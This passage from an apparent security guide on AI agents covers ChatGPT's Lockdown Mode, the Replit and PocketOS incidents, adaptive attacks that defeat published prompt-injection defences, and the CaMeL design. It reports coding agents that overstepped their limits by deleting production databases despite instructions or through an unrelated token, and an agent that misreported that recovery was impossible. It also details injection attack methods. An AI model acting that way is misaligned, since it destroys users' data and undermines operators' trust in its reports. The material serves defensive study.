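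Meta allows an agent to change properties partway through a session, for instance by browsing the web first and then losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The change must be one-way, because any injected text from the web is still in the context window. Starting a new session clears the context but not the data the agent reads. In ForcedLeak, the attacker's text was in the CRM, so every new session that opened the enquiry would have loaded it again.

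### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI uses the same reasoning in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts how data can leave. OpenAI announced it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

With the setting on, ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of live ones, so browsing sends no request outside OpenAI's network. Answers contain no images, so data can't leave through an image as it did in ForcedLeak. OpenAI enforces these limits with ordinary software, so they work even if the model follows every injected instruction.

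The setting doesn't stop the injection itself. OpenAI's help page for it, *Lockdown Mode*, warns that instructions in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still affect what ChatGPT does and how accurate its answers are.

OpenAI also does not guarantee that no data will escape. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, the company names three remaining risks: apps that the user has enabled, unforeseen combinations of features, and new techniques. Apps are probably the most important risk for organisations, whose administrators can choose which apps and app actions stay available. If an administrator allows an app to send email to anyone, an attack like PipeLeak might still work.

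Lockdown Mode makes ChatGPT much less useful. It turns off Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, and Deep Research, which writes long reports from many web sources. It also restricts live connections to other services, file downloads and network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. OpenAI originally aimed the setting at a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considered it unnecessary for most users. In June it added that people might also turn it on temporarily, such as when working with sensitive information.

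Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits don't depend on another AI system that an attacker could also fool. But he also took the mode's existence to imply that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI comes close to agreeing, since at the mode's launch it also began putting "Elevated Risk" labels on some features that use the network and said the industry's safeguards did not yet fully address the risks of such features.

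## Replit, 2025: a coding agent deletes a production database

Excessive agency can do serious damage without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Replit's browser-based platform lets people build software by describing what they want. No prompt injection was involved. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing, but it still had the access it needed to delete his data.

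### What happened

Lemkin had spent nine days building an app around a database of business contacts. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had deleted the database during what Fortune (2025) describes as a "code and action freeze". The agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" (Tom's Hardware, *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*). Lemkin had also told it to show him all proposed changes before making them (SFist, *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up*, 2025).

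Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database", meaning the live one, and that this should never be possible. NDTV, which reproduces his post, wrote that the agent had deleted a code base, but both Masad and Lemkin described a database.

Other details come from only one side. The number of lost records, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, comes from the agent's own message, although Lemkin's company, SaaStr, repeats it in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. That article also says Lemkin warned the agent about the freeze eleven times in capital letters. In The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), however, his remark about the eleven warnings follows a different complaint, that the agent had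 filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people.

Why the agent deleted the database is the least certain part of the incident. The agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is generated text and may not match the actual cause. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, when Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. A log of the agent's commands and their results would be much better evidence than its own account. Masad promised a postmortem.

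After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he couldn't get the data back. On 19 July Lemkin wrote that Replit's rollback feature had worked after all. Fortune credits him with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

Lemkin called the false report a lie, but a lack of information would also explain it. By SaaStr's account, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks. Lemkin could have checked the agent's claim, since The Stack found that Replit's "quick start" guide described a rollback that included database changes. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged it.

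### Why the freeze did not hold

The instruction to change nothing was text in the agent's context window. It made a destructive command less likely, but nothing outside the model enforced it. When the model produced such a command anyway, Replit's software ran it. The database had no information about the freeze and accepted the command because the login had permission to delete records.

An access control works at that last step, when the database receives the command. If the login has no permission to delete, the database returns an error, whatever led the model to issue the command. An instruction to the model can't block it this way, even if repeated eleven times. An agent that breaks an instruction in only one action out of a thousand is still likely to break it during a long project.

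Instructions can also be hard to apply. Some tests write to a database or reset it, so running one may violate a freeze even when it seems allowed. The Register reports that Lemkin found Replit couldn't guarantee it would run a test without deleting a database. On 20 July he posted that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and he wrote that the agent violated another freeze seconds later.

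### Which root causes were present

All three of OWASP's root causes contributed, but excessive permissions mattered most. Replit later said, in an announcement carried by PulseAugur, that its apps had "used a single database for both development and live customer data". An agent building an app needs to create, alter and delete tables, and Replit's agent was doing so in the database that held the real records.

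A Replit spokesperson told The Cyber Express that developers could already separate the two databases by hand (*Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It*, 2025). SaaStr's team hadn't realised that the two were the same. It seems unreasonable to expect customers to notice this when they chose the product to avoid dealing with such things, so separate databases needed to be the default.

Excessive functionality is a less clear-cut cause, because a coding agent needs some destructive commands to do its job. But it needed none during the code freeze, and Replit offered no mode that disabled them.

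The agent had too much autonomy because it could run the deletion without asking. Lemkin had demanded approval, but only in the prompt. A confirmation step in Replit's code would have paused the command until he answered, and he could have saved the data by refusing if he had recognised the danger.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced several remedies within days. They address different failures, and only the separation of databases would have reliably protected the live data.

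| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Effect it would have had in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate development and production databases, with the agent limited to development | Permissions | The agent could have deleted only test data |
| Planning-only mode, in which the agent discusses the app but doesn't change it | Functionality and autonomy | It would have prevented the deletion if Lemkin had used it throughout the freeze |
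| Staging environments, where developers try out changes before release | Untested changes reaching users | None, as long as the agent could still reach the live database |
| One-click restore | Slow or uncertain recovery | The deletion would still have happened, but recovery would have been easier |
| Access to Replit's documentation for the agent | False statements about recovery | The agent would have been more likely to suggest the rollback |

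The planning mode lets a customer keep talking to the agent without risk, but it doesn't lock the app against changes once the customer goes back to building. Tom's Hardware took the mode to mean that a code freeze would now be enforced. SaaStr disagreed, and its reading seems right.

Replit took longer to separate development and production databases for all its customers. The separation was in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on it. The spokesperson told The Cyber Express that the agent could not modify production data "under any circumstance", but Replit's current customer guide, *Development and production databases*, still explains how to check whether an older app uses one database for both.

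Under the current design, the agent reads live data through a read replica, a copy that the platform keeps up to date and the agent cannot change. The development and production databases have separate connection details, and the agent's sessions get only the development ones.

The agent can still damage live data in two ways. First, when a customer publishes a new version, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one. If the agent has removed a column, publishing can delete the real data in it. Replit flags such changes and applies them only after the customer approves, and the customer can first test the app on a temporary copy of production. Second, the customer may have connected a database from another company. Replit doesn't manage permissions for that database, and the spokesperson advised developers to restrict access to such systems themselves.

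The read replica also doesn't protect confidentiality, because an agent that can read customer records still has access to the private data an attacker would need for a theft like ForcedLeak.

### PocketOS, 2026

Agents have continued to cause this kind of damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases with no attacker involved, although Cyera sells products meant to prevent them. In a case covered by Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

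The PocketOS incident of April 2026 is better documented than most because both the customer and its hosting provider published accounts. PocketOS makes reservation software for car rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes a Cursor coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, doing a routine task in a staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting provider, Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used a single request to delete the volume, which held the production database.

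In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway confirms the token, the request and the deletion. The agent's reasoning is less certain because, as The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* cautions, part of the story comes from the chatbot itself.

Crane had created the token to manage web domains, and he complained that every Railway token had full power over a customer's account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace or one project, but admitted that the process for creating them didn't make the difference obvious. Even a project token might have been too broad for managing domains. Crane also wanted developers to be able to restrict tokens by operation, so that a domain token couldn't delete storage.

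Crane restored a three-month-old backup, and his customers spent a Saturday serving drivers whose bookings were missing. He believed the newer backups had been deleted with the volume. According to Abdelwahab, they only appeared unavailable, and Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reported that Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full.

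Most of the controls missing at Replit were missing here too.

| Control | Replit, 2025 | PocketOS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Missing | Partial: PocketOS had a staging environment, but the token also reached production |
| Credentials limited to the task | Missing | Missing |
| Approval enforced by code | Missing | Missing |
| Reversible deletion | Available, although the agent denied it | Available in Railway's dashboard but not through the interface the agent used |
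| Recovery that the owner had tested | No sign of it | No sign of it for the recent backups |

PocketOS had written rules as well. The rule the agent later quoted banned destructive commands in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The agent described the deletion as a violation, but the rule's wording didn't cover storage volumes. A token that could only manage domains would have blocked the deletion even if nobody had foreseen it, whereas the rule's author would have had to think of every dangerous command in advance. Crane similarly concluded that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing."

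### Controls a developer can apply

Development and production need separate databases and credentials, and the agent should run where only the development credentials exist. As the PocketOS token shows, a separate database isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands on a developer's computer can usually read any file the developer can, including old configuration files with forgotten passwords. A container or virtual machine that holds only the project's files avoids this. The developer can test the separation by trying to reach production from inside the agent's environment with every credential stored there, and every attempt should fail.

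**Read-only credentials.** Sometimes an agent needs live data, for example to investigate a bug. In PostgreSQL, the database system Replit uses, a developer can create a login for the agent with only the `SELECT` right on the tables it needs, so that the agent can read them but not change them. The developer can also enforce a data freeze by switching the agent to this login until the freeze ends. To freeze code, the developer can withdraw the agent's right to publish or to write to the shared repository.

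**Reversible operations.** A soft delete hides data at once but destroys it only after a delay. In an earlier post about how Railway built this for its dashboard, Abdelwahab describes a process that calculates a deletion time and marks the volume for removal then. The owner can cancel until that time. The protection has to cover every route to the data. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company closed this gap after the incident.

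The agent must also be unable to shorten the delay or empty the bin, so the final deletion should run under credentials it doesn't have. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, but a developer can still delay them. If the online shop held each refund for an hour before paying it, an employee would have time to cancel a wrong one.

**Tested backups.** A backup should be somewhere that the agent's credentials can't reach, or one command may delete both the data and the copy. A company can lose any work done since its last backup. With nightly copies, that is up to a day's work, but the version Crane first restored lacked three months of it. How long the backups are kept matters too, because an agent may corrupt records without anyone noticing. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, production databases have 7 or 28 days of history, depending on the customer's plan, so neither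 would help with an error discovered after five weeks.

To test a backup, the developer restores it into an empty database, compares the number of records with the original, starts the app on it and notes how long everything took. The test can reveal limits that are easy to miss in a manual. According to Replit's instructions, for instance, rolling back an app leaves the development database unchanged unless the customer selects an extra option, and never restores the production database. A customer who first tries a rollback in an emergency may end up with older code and still have the damaged data. A developer who has practised recovery also doesn't have to ask the agent whether it is possible.

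## Twelve published defences tested against adaptive attackers

Replit's agent broke a written rule without anyone trying to make it. Prompt injection is harder to defend against, because an attacker can study the defence and keep changing the injected text until something works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks adjusted to the particular defence. For most of these defences, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

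The paper is by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and it later appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference. Ten of the twelve defences target prompt injection, and the other two target jailbreaking.

### Four kinds of defence

The easiest defences to deploy change the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text, for example with special characters, and tells the model to treat the marked text as data. In the online shop, it would mark the delivery note before the support assistant read it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the last instruction the model reads comes from the user. RPO, a defence against jailbreaking, adds text that an algorithm has chosen to make the model harder to attack.

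Other defences train the model to rank instructions by where they come from. StruQ puts the developer's instructions and the outside data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model on examples of ignoring any instructions in the data. Meta SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that do what the user asked over answers that obey an injection. Circuit Breakers, the other jailbreaking defence, trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

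Filters, also called guardrails, leave the main model unchanged and use a second model to inspect its input or output. The study covered Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small language models that their makers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. In the shop, a filter would score the delivery note and withhold it from the assistant if the score was too high. The developer can make the filter stricter, but then it will also withhold more harmless notes.

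The last kind relies on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent twice, and in the second run it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the shop's assistant tries to issue the same refund in both runs, the delivery note it was summarising must have caused it, so MELON raises an alarm.

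Companies use some of these methods in their products. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines hardened system prompts with spotlighting and a filter called Prompt Shields.

### How the researchers counted success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. An "attempt" can mean a single piece of injected text or a whole campaign against one target, and the two ways of counting give very different rates.

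Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office work with simulated tools such as email and a calendar. The attacker uses an indirect injection to try to make the agent do something else, such as send an email to a particular address, and software checks whether the agent did it. The researchers used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. They left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic for today's agents.

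An automated attack could query each defended agent up to 800 times, and a scenario counted as a success for the attacker if any query worked. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and the Meta SecAlign version of Llama. The other four defences needed different benchmarks, so their results are not directly comparable.

The rules favoured the attacker in two ways. After each try against a filter, the attack software received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which a company would not normally show to outsiders. An attack also counted as successful even if the agent then failed to do the user's task, although in practice such a failure might alert the user.

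### Results by kind of defence

These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The "fixed attack" is a standard injection that comes with AgentDojo.

| Defence | Kind | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompt wording | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt wording | 21% | 95% | 73% |
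| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 58% |

Changing the prompt's wording did almost nothing. Several of the defences also did little against the fixed attack on this model, so a developer could have found their weakness by repeating the old test on a newer model, without an adaptive attack.

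PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it roughly halved the number of user tasks the agent completed. PromptGuard let the agent keep working but stopped very few attacks.

Defences that train the model to resist attacks did not do much better. The fixed attack succeeded in 5% of scenarios against Meta SecAlign, compared with 35% against the ordinary Llama model it is based on. The adaptive attack succeeded in 96%, compared with 100% against the ordinary model. Adaptive attacks also defeated StruQ, and they succeeded against Circuit Breakers every time.

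Keeping the workings of a defence secret did not help much. Against MELON on Llama, the attack succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge. A published defence should in any case survive an attacker who has read the paper. Cryptographers have worked on that assumption since Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Against Data Sentinel, the attackers got the model to do their task instead of the assigned one with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

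### The human testers

The researchers also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote injections by hand and watched how the agent reacted. The competitors didn't know which defences they might be facing, but they beat all 40 challenges.

In each of the 29 scenarios tried by both people and the automated attack, at least one person succeeded, while the automated attack succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with a single run of the automated attack, which might have done better with several runs. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the automated attack. Automated tests can therefore miss attacks that a skilled person would find, although an average person might miss them too.

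The competition also shows that a defence can look strong or weak depending on how successes are counted. In the challenge that used MELON to defend Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, only 0.4% of submissions succeeded, down from 11.1% without the defence. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but competitors still beat the challenge, and a real attacker needs only one success.

Comparisons of success rates across submissions are also unreliable. On five of six models, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard than without it. A filter is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably came from who took part in each challenge and what they had already learned.

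### Why a fixed test set overstates safety

In most machine learning, a test set is a sample of the cases a system will meet later. A test set of attacks is less representative, because it contains only wordings that other people wrote earlier, often for older models, and an attacker who finds that one wording fails will try another. The designer of a defence can also see the test wordings, and may train on them or adjust the defence until it blocks them.

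GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example. The fixed attack never succeeded against it, with or without a defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75% of scenarios on the undefended model. A developer who relied on the fixed attack alone would have concluded that the model needed no protection.

Filters can also fail because a good injection may not look like an injection. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office notes about a procedure to follow. The shop receives honest delivery notes that report damage and ask for a refund, and no filter can tell from the wording alone whether the sender is lying. Blocking all such notes would make the assistant useless for complaints.

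An adaptive test can show that a defence is weak, but it can't prove that a defence is secure, because a better attacker might still succeed. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask designers to try hard to break their own defences and to make it easy for others to try. They also warn against treating their attacks as a new target, since a defence built to stop only those attacks could still fail against others.

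*Adaptive Adversaries* measured how adaptation affects attacks on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In each of 21 scenarios, LLM attackers had up to 15 rounds and could respond to what the defending model did. They succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over all 15, so a test that stopped after one message would miss most of this weakness.

### Repeated attempts

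If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that cuts the success rate to 0.1% lowers that chance to about 10%, but an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts still has a 63% chance. Reducing the success rate tenfold means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which may or may not be a serious obstacle.

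Real attack attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security company Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred.

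The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts at each scenario would succeed in only about 43% of them. The simple formula overstates the danger in such cases.

The formula can also understate the chance of a successful attack, because attackers learn from their failures. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 1% chance in each of 15 independent rounds would have given an overall success rate of about 14%, but the attackers reached 19% against the weakest model. Developers should treat the formula as a warning that small chances add up over repeated attempts, and measure the success rate at several numbers of attempts.

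### Newer models in 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of attacks collected in a public competition. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, adds results for Opus 5, including a test with a much stronger attacker. The table shows the results with the model's extended reasoning on.

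| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Were the attacks adaptive? | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July | No | 2.0% within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Gray Swan benchmark, September | No | 4.8% within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Web browsing | No, red-teamers developed them against the older Opus 4.7 | 2.09% of attempts | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | Partly | 2.68% of attempts, 27 of 40 scenarios | 0.39%, 11 of 40 |
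| Coding, stronger attacker | Partly | 90.93% of attempts, 40 of 40 scenarios | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |

The added safeguards in the coding tests were "probes" that inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The browsing test combined these probes with a check on the agent's actions.

The coding attacks were only partly adaptive. Gray Swan trained the earlier attacker on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, but against older Claude models, and ran it unchanged against the new ones. It trained the stronger attacker on the test scenarios too, for longer and with more varied attacks. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive threat model, since real attackers don't usually know the exact situation in advance or get 200 attempts at it, which is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But Anthropic doesn't describe any tuning of the attacker against the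 probes, so an attacker who studied them might do better than 18.21%.

Opus 5 was the same model in both coding tests. The attack success rate rose from under 3% to over 90% because Gray Swan had built a better attacker. On the benchmark, the rate rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after Gray Swan added new scenarios and 670 new attacks, although a change in the test conditions may also have contributed.

That change makes the September figures harder to interpret. When a separate classifier flags a request as risky cybersecurity work, Anthropic's products pass it to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the September tests included these handovers. With the stronger attacker, 56.87% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but all the successes came through Opus 4.8 and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would resist the other attacks, because the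 classifier had already sent the requests that looked most suspicious to Opus 4.8. A successful attack also has much the same effect on the user whichever model handled the request.

The Decoder's headline after the July results, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstated the evidence. The 0% in the browsing tests was a real improvement over earlier models, but according to the September card, the attacks came from tests on an older model. Nobody had yet adapted them to Opus 5 and its safeguards.

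Developers should also be careful when comparing different companies' figures. VentureBeat contrasts a score of 0.963 that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% attack success rate that Anthropic published for one of its models. OpenAI's figure measures resistance to known attacks, and higher is better. Anthropic's is the percentage of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeeded in 129 browser environments. These two numbers therefore don't show which company's model is safer.

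### Do these defences raise the attacker's costs?

Supporters of these methods can reply that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable to be worth using. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. Their data can be used to estimate roughly how much extra work the defences create for attackers.

Against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, the automated attack needed a median of 13 queries to first succeed. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching raised this to 14, MELON and most of the filters to between 20 and 30, and PIGuard to 46. Changing the model made more difference than any of these defences, since the median for undefended GPT-5 Mini was 58. These medians exclude scenarios the attack never broke, so they somewhat understate the defences' benefit, but even a hundred automated queries cost an attacker very little.

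The probes in Anthropic's coding test did more, cutting the attack success rate from 90.93% to 18.21%. That raised the average number of attempts per success from about one to between five and six. The probes also stopped most individual attempts, which gives a company more warnings to act on.

Whether the extra attempts deter an attacker depends on where the attacker has to make them. An attacker who can test delivery notes only on the shop's own assistant must place an order each time, and the shop may notice the pattern. But if the shop uses an assistant that anyone can subscribe to, or a filter that anyone can download, the attacker can test notes privately and send the shop only the one that works. These tests don't even require the same model, since Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against models it had not trained on.

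These defences help most against attacks on many people at once. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the injection works on 5% of the assistants that read it, there are 50 victims. A defence that cuts the rate to 0.5% reduces that number to five.

These defences help much less when a single successful attack would be a disaster. Willison (2026) discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempted attacks. He accepted that training now makes attacks much harder, but still advised against systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. Zero successes in 6,000 independent attempts would show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.05%, but only for attackers like those who had already tried.

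These results support OWASP's advice to build the rest of the system as if some injections will succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise treats prompt injection in tool-using agents as a problem of authorisation rather than content.

Nasr and colleagues did not test defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL, which five of the team had helped to design. They reasoned that their attacks were bound to fail against these defences in most of the chosen scenarios, but noted that such defences suit fewer tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) ran cheap adaptive attacks against ten defences and found that some still gave protection, especially those that constrain the system around the model.

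## CaMeL: separating the plan from untrusted data

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning") limits what injected text can do after it has misled a model. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). A CaMeL agent writes its plan as a short program before it reads any outside text. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a policy before every tool call.

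### The dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on the design in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which splits an assistant between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but it never receives the contents of an email or a web page. The quarantined model reads such content but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes data between them.

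Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model outputs instructions for the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`, pass `$VAR1` to the quarantined model to summarise, store the result as `$VAR2`, and show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model handles only the variable names, so instructions in the email can't reach it.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

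The CaMeL paper pointed out another weakness. If the quarantined model looks up an email address in a file that an attacker has edited, the attacker can choose the address, and the privileged model will use it without seeing it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged this flaw in his pattern and welcomed the new design.

### One request, step by step

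In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. The user adds that the document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. From this request and the descriptions of the tools, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
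name     = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs this program, tags every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags record a value's sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). A value derived from another inherits its tags, so `name` and `address` both count as coming from the notes.

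Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small Python function that checks the arguments and their tags and then allows or denies the call. For example, policies could let the assistant read notes and files freely, but send email only if the recipient may read the attachment and the address either comes from a trusted source or is on the user's list of known contacts.

Now suppose that somebody who can edit the notes has planted a false address for Bob, along with instructions to use it.

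| Line of the program | Effect of the planted text | Policy check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the notes | It enters the program's data, but the privileged model doesn't see it | Allows the call |
| 2. Extract the document's name | None in this attack | None, since the quarantined model has no tools |
| 3. Extract Bob's address | The quarantined model returns the attacker's address | None, for the same reason |
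| 4. Fetch the document | None in this attack | Allows the call |
| 5. Send the email | The document would go to the attacker | Blocks the call or asks the user, because the address came from the notes and isn't a known contact |

The injection succeeds at line 3, but the policy stops the theft at line 5. With the plain dual-model pattern, the email would have been sent.

The policy checks the address's tags, not whether the address is correct. Bob's real address would have the same tags if it came from the notes, so the policy would stop that email too unless Bob was a known contact. CaMeL can therefore block attacks in wordings that nobody has seen before, but it also blocks some legitimate work. A developer could avoid many of these interruptions by having the program take addresses from a staff directory that outsiders can't edit.

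The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that line 4 fetches the company's salary list. The reader tags would stop the email if Bob isn't allowed to see salaries. If he is, the wrong document goes out without breaking any policy.

The split may also improve privacy. Willison notes that the quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own computer might be able to do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the user's request but not their email.

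### What CaMeL guarantees

CaMeL's main guarantee is that untrusted content can't add a tool call to the program. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information determine every path the program can take. CaMeL also guarantees that each tool call satisfies the policy for that tool. It therefore permits all three parts of the lethal trifecta in one agent but controls how data moves between them.

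Both guarantees hold only if the user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes in text from a hostile website gives that text directly to the privileged model. The guarantees also depend on the tags being correct, the interpreter having no gaps and the policies forbidding what the developer wants to forbid.

CaMeL does not guarantee that its answers are true. As with OWASP's mail assistant, an injection can still falsify a summary, and the program will show it to the user as planned. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. Text planted in the calendar can rewrite the message, although it can't change the recipient.

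Untrusted data can also affect which branch of a program runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that look at a screen and click on it. These agents' programs include steps for closing cookie notices, and an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could get the agent to click through to an attacker's site. The paper calls this "branch steering". Policies help little here, because the same click could close a notice or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

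A badly chosen program can make the main guarantee almost useless. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) includes a test task in which the agent had to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. No text could add a tool call, but the program already contained every call an attacker might want. The attack succeeded only with the policies switched off.

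Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the way CaMeL's interpreter tracks data:

- If a program skips a line that would have marked a variable as secret, the variable stays public. But the fact that the program skipped the line can itself reveal a secret, such as whether a bank balance is above some amount.
- When a program fails, CaMeL tries again using code outside the tracked interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of secret data, and repeated attempts can reveal more.
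- When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the interpreter can treat the result as trusted.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, whose flexible types and error handling make programs hard to analyse in advance. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal methods to show that tags that follow data but ignore branches do not protect every plan. A better interpreter could fix these implementation faults. Garby and colleagues built one and proved its security properties with a proof checker.

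### Results on AgentDojo

The CaMeL team evaluated the design on AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues also used. The benchmark simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and the messaging application Slack. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it places injections where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as in the body of an email.

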